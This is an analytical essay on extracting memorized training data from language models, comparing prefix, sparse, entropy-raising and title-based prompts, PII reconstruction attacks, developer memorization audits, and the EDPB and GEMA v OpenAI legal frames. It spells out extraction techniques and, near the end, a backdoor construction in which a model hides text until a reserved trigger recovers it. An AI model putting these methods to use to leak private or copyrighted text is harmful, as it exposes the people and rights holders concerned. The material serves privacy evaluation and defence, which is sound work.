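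"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" repeats an earlier extraction attack on nine models whose training data is public, so a computer could check the output. Each prompt was five consecutive tokens from a random place in Wikipedia. The study generated a billion tokens from each model and searched the training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output tokens were part of a match, which gave 365,000 to 2.9 million different 50-token strings per model. Earlier attacks had found less mostly because their output was hard to check.

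Generating 500 times as much output from GPT-Neo 6B yielded about 50 times as many distinct training strings, over 30 million in all. A small sample can also be misleading about how much a model has memorized. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct training text than GPT-Neo 6B, but it ran out of new text sooner and turned out to have memorized less.

Random prompts still missed most of the passages found by a prefix test, which prompts the model with the text that precedes each passage in the training data. GPT-Neo 6B completed 5,010 passages in the prefix test, and 1,799 of them (36%) also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from random prompts. Passages with many copies in the training data were easier to extract with either method. Another 618 passages appeared only with random prompts, probably because the prefix test used greedy decoding and gave the model one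 try at each.

The Pythia models trained on deduplicated data copied slightly more than those trained on the original data (0.58% against 0.45% of tokens for the 1.4-billion-parameter version), which is hard to explain. Nasr and colleagues think the deduplication was too coarse to help much, but they don't identify the cause of the increase. Removing near-identical documents from C4 cut unprompted copying about tenfold in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so coarseness can't be the full explanation.

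### Prompts that leave the model uncertain

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, tried to find out what a model is doing just before it starts to recite. They measured its uncertainty about each next token as the entropy of its prediction:

$$H_t = -\sum_{u} p_{t,u} \log p_{t,u}$$

Here $p_{t,u}$ is the probability that the model gives token $u$ at position $t$. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and largest when it considers every token equally likely. Entropy showed a sustained rise before Llama 2 70B lost track of a repetitive task and began to recite training text. Other failures usually did not follow a rise that large and long. In the researchers' example, the recited text is the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd".

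They then searched for short token strings that kept a model's entropy as high as possible, and used them as prompts. The table shows the share of 500 outputs from each base model that contained a long match with public training datasets.

| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| 20 random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
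| Tokens chosen to raise uncertainty | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

Random tokens did about as well as Wikipedia fragments, so using real text gained the attacker nothing. The random tokens are also a partial control for the main result, because they are just as meaningless as the chosen tokens but led to at most half as many copies. However, the original observation about entropy probably rests on few cases, since repetitive tasks in the same comparison led Llama 2 70B to a verbatim match only once in 500 tries. Ko and colleagues say only that high uncertainty seems necessary for this kind of recitation but is not sufficient.

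When a sparse prompt doesn't strongly favour any one continuation, a model may fall back on text it has memorized, and each correct token then makes the next one more certain. Carlini and colleagues relied on the same shift from uncertainty to certainty in 2020, when they raised GPT-2's temperature for the first 20 tokens and then lowered it.

These percentages are much higher than those of Nasr and colleagues, probably mostly because the two studies count different things. With five-token Wikipedia prompts, Nasr and colleagues found that 0.79% of the tokens from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA belonged to long matches. Ko and colleagues used the same kind of prompt and found a match in 7.0% of the model's outputs, but one short copy was enough to count a whole output. The two studies also searched different databases.

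None of these prompts lets an attacker choose which text the model reproduces. Ko and colleagues found that the model often copied highly structured text, such as factual summaries, software metadata and formal institutional prose. Their search also needs full access to the model's parameters, which limits it to open models for now.

### A subject or a title

An attacker who knows what a text is about can prompt a model with a description of it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave GPT-4o detailed plot summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books and asked it to write the passages. GPT-4o followed the plots but never copied more than 26 words in a row, well short of the 50-token standard.

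That result probably reflects GPT-4o's post-training more than what it has memorized. In the same study, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced far more of the books than its post-trained version did. The measure was weak because it counted matches as short as five words, which a model could assemble from words in the summary, as Cooper and colleagues point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. But both versions of Llama had the same kind of help, so that help can't easily explain the difference between them.

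A title or label that appears next to the text in the training data, like the benchmark identifiers that OpenAI used, can work better than a description written by the attacker. The description has no such link to the original wording, and a base model can plausibly continue from it in many other ways.

Nasr and colleagues also extracted long passages of training text from deployed chat models in 2023, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes extracting long, near-verbatim passages of books from such models.

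### Facts about a person

Some attackers want personal data but don't care whose it is. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, gave 5,000 email headers with no names filled in to GPT-J 6B. The output contained 374 different email addresses that occur in the Enron emails, about one for every 13 prompts. A few may be chance combinations of a common name and a familiar domain. Larger models and more repetition of an address in the training data both raised the yield.

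Getting a particular person's address is much harder. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-Neo produced nearly 9% of the addresses when prompted with the text that preceded them, but almost none when prompted with an ordinary sentence containing the person's name. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) also compares an attacker who has the preceding text with one who has little more than a name.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested attackers with levels of knowledge between these two. They fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations to which they had added invented email addresses, cities and dates of birth. Every attacker knew the target's name. Some knew nothing else, while others also had some background attributes, a few keywords about the person's case or a summary of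 up to two sentences. The best informed had the whole conversation with the personal details removed.

Even limited knowledge of the case substantially improved recovery of the hidden details. The attacker didn't need the original wording, whereas the base models that More and colleagues tested reproduced far less training data when even a few tokens of a true prefix were missing. This is probably because one conversation is a far larger share of a small fine-tuning set than of a web-scale corpus, and because the model was trained to answer questions about such cases.

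To account for lucky guesses, since a model may give a big city or a common date a high probability for anyone, Furukawa and Oprea compared each candidate's probability after a prompt about the target with its probability after a prompt that named only the type of detail, such as "The date of birth is". A candidate moved up the ranking if the information about the target made it more likely. This comparison is close to the ratio that Tiwari and colleagues used to separate memorization from prediction. It requires the model's token probabilities, which not every product provides.

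### The opening of the document

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection used to train several open models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from the first few words of the first chapter, which anyone with a sample page can supply.

But the book is an exception. Across random passages from Books3, the same model's extraction rate was about 0.6%, and most of the 200 books were less than 2% extractable. The rate was below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was among the authors who sued Meta. An attacker who prompted the model with that book's opening page would get a plausible second page that almost certainly differs from the real one.

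Between these extremes, a model has memorized only parts of a book. An attacker who has only the opening will probably get stuck at the first gap, because the model's output stops matching the book there. The model may still have memorized passages after the gap, but extracting them takes a prompt from later in the book.

### How many tries it takes

An attacker can ask more than once. If a passage has probability $p$ of appearing in one output, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent tries is

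$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A passage with $p = 0.001$ has only a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 tries. To find the number of tries needed for a chance $c$, the formula can be turned round:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $c = 0.95$ and $p = 0.001$ this gives 2,995 tries. When $p$ is small, a 95% chance always takes about $3/p$ tries.

According to Cooper and colleagues' 2025 figures, passages with at least a 50% probability of being reproduced cover 43% of *Harry Potter*, and five tries are enough for each of them. Passages with at least a 1% probability cover 91% of the book, and about 300 tries are enough for each. In every case, the prompt was the 50 tokens before the passage.

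The same calculation explains a gap that Cooper and colleagues found in their 2026 paper on first principles. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book verbatim within 100,000 tries per passage, or 18.7% if up to five token changes per passage are acceptable. The weakest memorized passages have a probability of about $10^{-21}$, so getting one of them at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

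A novel of 200,000 tokens has 4,000 separate 50-token passages, so 100,000 tries at each would take 400 million queries. The researchers also prompted the model with the book's own text every time. The 12.3% is therefore a generous estimate for an attacker who doesn't have the book.

Random sampling also underestimates what an attacker with access to token probabilities can extract, because such an attacker can search for likely text directly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, developed a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. On *The Da Vinci Code*, it returned 800 candidates for each passage, and the exact text was among them for 10.4% of the book. That is most of what 100,000 random samples would find, and the search takes only about as much computation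 as 20 random samples per passage.

An attacker without the book can't tell which of the 800 candidates is right. If they take the most probable one, they get 6.1% of the book verbatim and 13.6% with small errors. Random sampling has the same problem, because 100,000 queries for a passage return many wrong versions along with the right one. The researchers needed the book to identify the right one.

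### Whether a limit on prompt length would help

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues proposed limiting prompt length. This would hinder an attacker who has a long extract and wants the rest, such as someone who can read the free opening of a paywalled article. In the 2025 book tests, prefixes of up to 800 tokens extracted more of the partly memorized books than prefixes of 25 or 50 did, so a limit would protect some of that text, although the gains levelled off and some sections were not extracted at any length.

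Limiting prompt length would do little for thoroughly memorized text such as *Harry Potter*, and nothing against prompts of a few tokens or none. Any limit strict enough to make a difference would also stop people from using a model to summarize a report or work on a large program. That tradeoff may have been reasonable in 2022, but coding agents now write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one session.

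Limiting repeated queries is more promising against attackers seeking passages that the model rarely produces. An attacker limited to 100 tries has about a 10% chance of seeing a passage with $p = 0.001$. Withholding token probabilities would block the beam search and the ranking method that Furukawa and Oprea used. Neither measure stops text that appears on the first try. A company can also compare the output with an index of known text, as GitHub does with Copilot's suggestions, which catches long verbatim copies whatever the prompt was.

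### Why sparse prompts are hard to aim

An attacker needs far more tries for a 95% chance of extracting one particular document than for a 95% chance of extracting any training text. The first two rows below use Barmina and colleagues' rates for Comma with no prompt. The last row assumes a model trained on 360 million documents, the size of C4, that reproduces each document in proportion to its share of the data.

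| What the attacker wants | Chance per try | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any long match with the training data | 17.7% | 16 |
| Any long match that occurs only once in the data | 6.6% | 44 |
| One particular document that occurs once | 1 in 360 million | about 1.1 billion |

Sparse prompts therefore let an attacker collect training text in bulk with little effort. They suit an attacker who wants to show that a model recites its training data, collect whatever addresses come out, or copy a developer's post-training data by using chat markers. The attacker still has to separate real training text from text the model made up. When Carlini and colleagues picked out the GPT-2 samples that looked most likely to be memorized in 2020, about a third turned out to be.

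Sparse prompts are nearly useless for extracting text about a chosen person or from a chosen document, unless that text is repeated so often in the training data that the model produces it by default. Even the table's figure of 1.1 billion tries is an optimistic estimate for the attacker, because Kandpal and colleagues' models so rarely generated text that appeared only once in their training data.

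## Which prompts a privacy evaluation should use

A developer testing its own model faces few of an attacker's difficulties. It can prompt with any training document, search all the training data for matches, and sample as often as its budget allows. But published tests mostly prompt with the first 50 tokens of a training document, text that an attacker often lacks and an ordinary user almost never types.

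### What developers publish

Google has run nearly the same test on several generations of models. For *Gemma* (2024), which introduced its open Gemma models, it drew 10,000 documents from each training corpus and ran the standard prefix-suffix test, prompting with 50 tokens and checking the next 50. Some of the memorized text contained potentially personal data. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same test on more than 700,000 documents, which found no personal information in the matches. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no section on memorization and mentions only that the developers filtered the data to reduce the risk of recitation.

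*VaultGemma* (2025) shows the limits of this test most clearly. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy, tested it on about a million samples from across the training data, and detected no memorization. Every Gemma model Google had trained without differential privacy showed some memorization, though newer ones showed less.

Zero successes in a million tries is consistent with a true rate as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. If a training set held 10 billion passages, the model could recite 30,000 of them and the test could still find none.

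Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used a public benchmark of 100-token sequences that each occur at least five times in the Pile and whose first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of 14,460 sequences exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. In one case, it was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash and produced the second half, which can't be inferred from the first because the hash is effectively random.

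The two results are compatible because differential privacy limits the influence of one record, so it protects text much less when the text occurs in many records. But Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that it contained these sequences. They also ran no control on unseen text, so the hash is better evidence of memorization than the percentage.

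They also tried short prompts such as "Email address of" followed by a common first name. Two of 200 queries returned details that they traced to real people. I would not read that as a 1% leakage rate, because six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts. Many of the 200 queries must have been repeats, which return the same output under greedy decoding.

### The Mimir audits

*Mimir*, the report on a Danish and English model with 1.8 billion parameters, adds prompts that contain no training text. The model's developers, who include the researchers behind PropMe, tested its first version on four groups of data that might raise copyright concerns. They left out sources that were openly licensed, in the public domain or synthesized from such material.

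The first audit used 1,000 everyday sentences and, for each group of data, 500 prefixes of 50 tokens. It searched about 141 million training documents for matches. The everyday sentences led to a long match in only two documents. The table shows the results for the prefixes. The last column shows what the share would have been if each prefix had led the model to copy one document, with no repeats.

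| Data | Documents searched | Documents with a long match | Share | Share if all 500 prefixes had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from sources under agreement | 11,989,549 | 26 | 0.00022% | 0.0042% |
| Uncertain whether owners had opted out | 1,794,829 | 271 | 0.015% | 0.028% |
| Probably no opt-out | 92,415,358 | 293 | 0.00032% | 0.00054% |
| Other synthetic and reasoning data | 34,790,768 | 257 | 0.00074% | 0.0014% |

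The shares are tiny mainly because the developers divided by the number of documents searched rather than the number of prompts. Even a model that recited after every prefix would have scored well below a tenth of a percent. The counts also don't show how many prompts led to a copy, since one output can match hundreds of documents that share a formula. The developers' reading of the matched text is more reassuring than the shares, because many of the longer matches were number sequences, code and mathematical problems.

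The second audit is easier to interpret because it divides the number of exact matches by the number of tests. Given 64 tokens, the model produced the next 64 exactly in 5,562 of 136.6 million tests, or about one in 24,600. A language model and then a person reviewed the matches and classed 61 as coherent prose and one as expressive prose. The most worrying case was a predictable continuation of a repetitive traditional song.

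Neither audit used empty prompts or a control on unseen text. Mimir was trained to predict only answers, not the questions before them, and the description of the audits doesn't specify whether the prefixes came from questions or answers. If many came from questions, the test would partly measure text that the model never had to predict. Mimir's developers acknowledge that longer prefixes or adaptive prompts might extract more.

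### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose a clinic trains a model on a million documents. A thousand of them are copies of one notice containing a receptionist's private phone number, and the model has memorized nothing else. With no prompt, it writes the notice in 3% of its outputs.

An evaluator who tests the openings of 500 random documents has a 61% chance (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61) of drawing no copy of the notice and reporting zero memorization. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten copies, for a reported rate of 0.1%. That rate sounds negligible, even though a thousand unprompted samples from the model will contain the phone number about 30 times.

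A second clinic trains on a million different patient letters, and its model memorizes 50,000 of them. After post-training, the model answers an empty message by asking how it can help, so 10,000 outputs generated without a prompt contain no letters. The prefix test on 500 random letters finds about 25. A former employee who kept the first lines of a letter has a one in twenty chance of getting the rest from the model.

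OLMo 3 recited training data far more often with no prompt than after matching prefixes, while DFM Decoder rarely recited its English training data until it received English text.

### Choices that change the result

The choice of prompt also depends on which version of the model the evaluator tests. For a base model, the sparse prompt is the marker that starts a text. For a chat model, it should include the marker that opens a user's turn, because that marker brings out post-training data. A developer can easily run this test even if its product doesn't let customers run it.

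Testing at a single prefix length doesn't show how long a prompt an attacker would need. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) describes a better measure, the number of prompt tokens needed to extract a text, which should be as high as possible for private data. An address that the model reproduces after five tokens is a much greater risk than one that needs 500.

Where a prompt starts in a passage matters as well as its length. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the Apertus models with 500-token prefixes that started at different points, up to 2,048 tokens into each passage. Among the 5% of passages that the models had memorized best, recall rose and fell with the starting point, and different passages had high recall at different points. A test that always begins at the first token would miss some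 of these passages.

Adding surrounding text can raise or lower a result. In the PDF example from Satvaty and colleagues, an unrelated page of programming questions raised the probability of the true continuation from about one in 1.5 trillion to about one in 47, although the continuation was only a numbered list. An evaluator who tests with surrounding text therefore also needs to run the same prompts on unseen text.

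Repeated sampling finds text that a single greedy answer misses. Diwan and colleagues raised VaultGemma's exact completions from 7.6% to 9.8% by taking five samples per prompt. Token probabilities can replace sampling for exact copies, but near-copies are harder to measure this way. Hayes and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000, a 50-token suffix has 1.6 million variants with one token changed, so the practical way to estimate near-copying is to generate many outputs and count the near-copies.

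The evaluator then has to decide what to compare the outputs with. Checking only the true continuation takes little compute, but in PropMe it missed most of the long matches that followed matching prefixes. Searching all the training data requires building an index first, which took Barmina and colleagues 60,000 to 70,000 CPU hours for OLMo 3. That is small next to the compute used to train a large model, and the index can be reused for every later test.

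Controls help prevent the opposite mistake, counting ordinary prediction as memorization. In the Apertus tests, book passages that the models never trained on scored almost as high on ROUGE-L as passages that occurred 128 times in the training data (0.178 against 0.188). Hernández-Cano and colleagues also found that tables, recipe lists and contents pages scored high because the models had learned their templates. For personal data, the matched comparison and conformal test described earlier serve the same purpose.

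Some audits measure only the probabilities a model assigns to a known passage given its opening, without generating text. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that this method can fail in both directions. They construct one model that such an audit flags as having memorized a text, although an attacker can't distinguish the text from equally likely decoys. Another passes every such audit but outputs the text when given a reserved trigger. They confirmed the second case on fine-tuned models with billions of parameters, where one prompt recovered the text word for word. Hiding text this way requires control of the training run, so it matters more to someone who receives a model from an untrusted supplier, or who checks whether a company has deleted data, than to a developer testing its own model.

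Finally, an evaluation should report results for rare and duplicated text separately. An average over random documents mostly reflects text that occurs once, which is how VaultGemma could score zero. Frequent text consists largely of licences and famous passages, so an average over it can look alarming even when little private text is at risk. Both results are needed because privacy law and copyright law cover different texts.

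### What regulators and courts count

EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case.

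A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or somebody else is reasonably likely to use. The Board sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no particular prompt, but it lists resistance to attacks such as regurgitation among the evidence that authorities can consider.

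The phrase "intentionally or not" makes sparse and everyday prompts relevant, because a model that outputs a phone number nobody asked for has disclosed it without an attack. The phrase "reasonably likely" makes the right amount of context depend on what people actually have. Almost anybody can supply a name, but only someone who has seen a letter, such as its recipient, can supply its opening. If a prompt already contains most of an email address, getting the rest back is weak evidence of extraction. A single 50-token prefix test covers only one of these situations. No prompt test covers the first condition in full, since someone who holds the model's parameters can do more than send it prompts.

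The Munich Regional Court decided GEMA v OpenAI, a copyright case, on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued over nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store copies of particular training data, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

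The court sided with GEMA on both points, finding that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters, which it treated as a reproduction in the legal sense, and that the outputs also infringed copyright. The exception for text and data mining did not cover this. The judgment was not final when the court announced it.

The short prompts helped to show where the words came from, since a brief request for a song's lyrics doesn't contain them, and the court considered the lyrics too long and complex for a match by chance. The court also held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, partly because the prompts were so simple. If GEMA had pasted in the first verse and asked for the second, the output would still have been evidence of memorization, but OpenAI could have argued more plausibly that the user had steered the model.

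The ruling is also hard to reconcile with how developers define their tests. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes memorization as a model's ability to produce near-copies under suitable instructions, and denies that this means the model "contains" its training data. But the Munich court treated memorized lyrics as present in the model. On the court's view, text that a developer finds with a long prefix may be a legal problem even if no customer ever sees it.

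Standard tests don't cover the kind of prompt that GEMA used, which asks for a song by name. Such a prompt isn't a prefix, because it quotes none of the lyrics, but it is far more specific than an everyday sentence. PropMe also left out this kind of prompt. Famous songs are heavily duplicated, so a developer who reports only on rare text would leave out the works that the GEMA case was about.

### Worst-case tests or ordinary use

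Diwan and colleagues argue that developers should test the sequences a model is most likely to have memorized, alongside random samples. The argument for treating such tests as decisive is that an evaluator can't foresee every user. A company can't recall a model once it has published the parameters, and a single disclosure may be enough to harm the person concerned. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the prefix test as a loose upper bound, which suggests that a model that passes it is safe.

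Current prefix tests use random documents and one prefix length, so they don't test the worst case. The worst case would also include attackers who already hold most of a document, and giving them the rest may do little harm. Defenders of worst-case testing can answer both objections by testing text that appears often in the training data, at several prefix lengths, and by limiting prompts to what a plausible attacker would have. This is close to what the European Data Protection Board asks for.

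Others would give more weight to ordinary use. Barmina and colleagues call reproduction under non-adversarial prompts the more direct sign of leakage, because the text reaches people who weren't trying to get it. The Munich case began with ordinary requests. A company deciding whether to filter outputs also needs to know which users will see copied text and how often, and it can learn this from ordinary-use tests.

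A measured rate of training-data reproduction in ordinary use is only as reliable as the sample of prompts behind it, and the Mimir audit shows how small such a rate can look. A low average also doesn't measure the risk to a particular person or songwriter. Barmina and colleagues warn that their scores don't correspond to any legal threshold, and that a low score isn't evidence that a given document is safe. Judging the risk to one rights holder would require the absolute rates under both kinds of prompt and a threshold set by someone else.

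Worst-case tests should decide whether a developer can claim that a model is anonymous, because the legal condition includes deliberate attempts to extract data. Tests of ordinary use are better for choosing a product's filters. A developer that now publishes only a prefix test could improve it most easily by sampling the model with no prompt and searching the training data for the output, because it wouldn't have to guess which documents to test. A developer worried about a case like GEMA's should also ask its chat model for well-known works by title.
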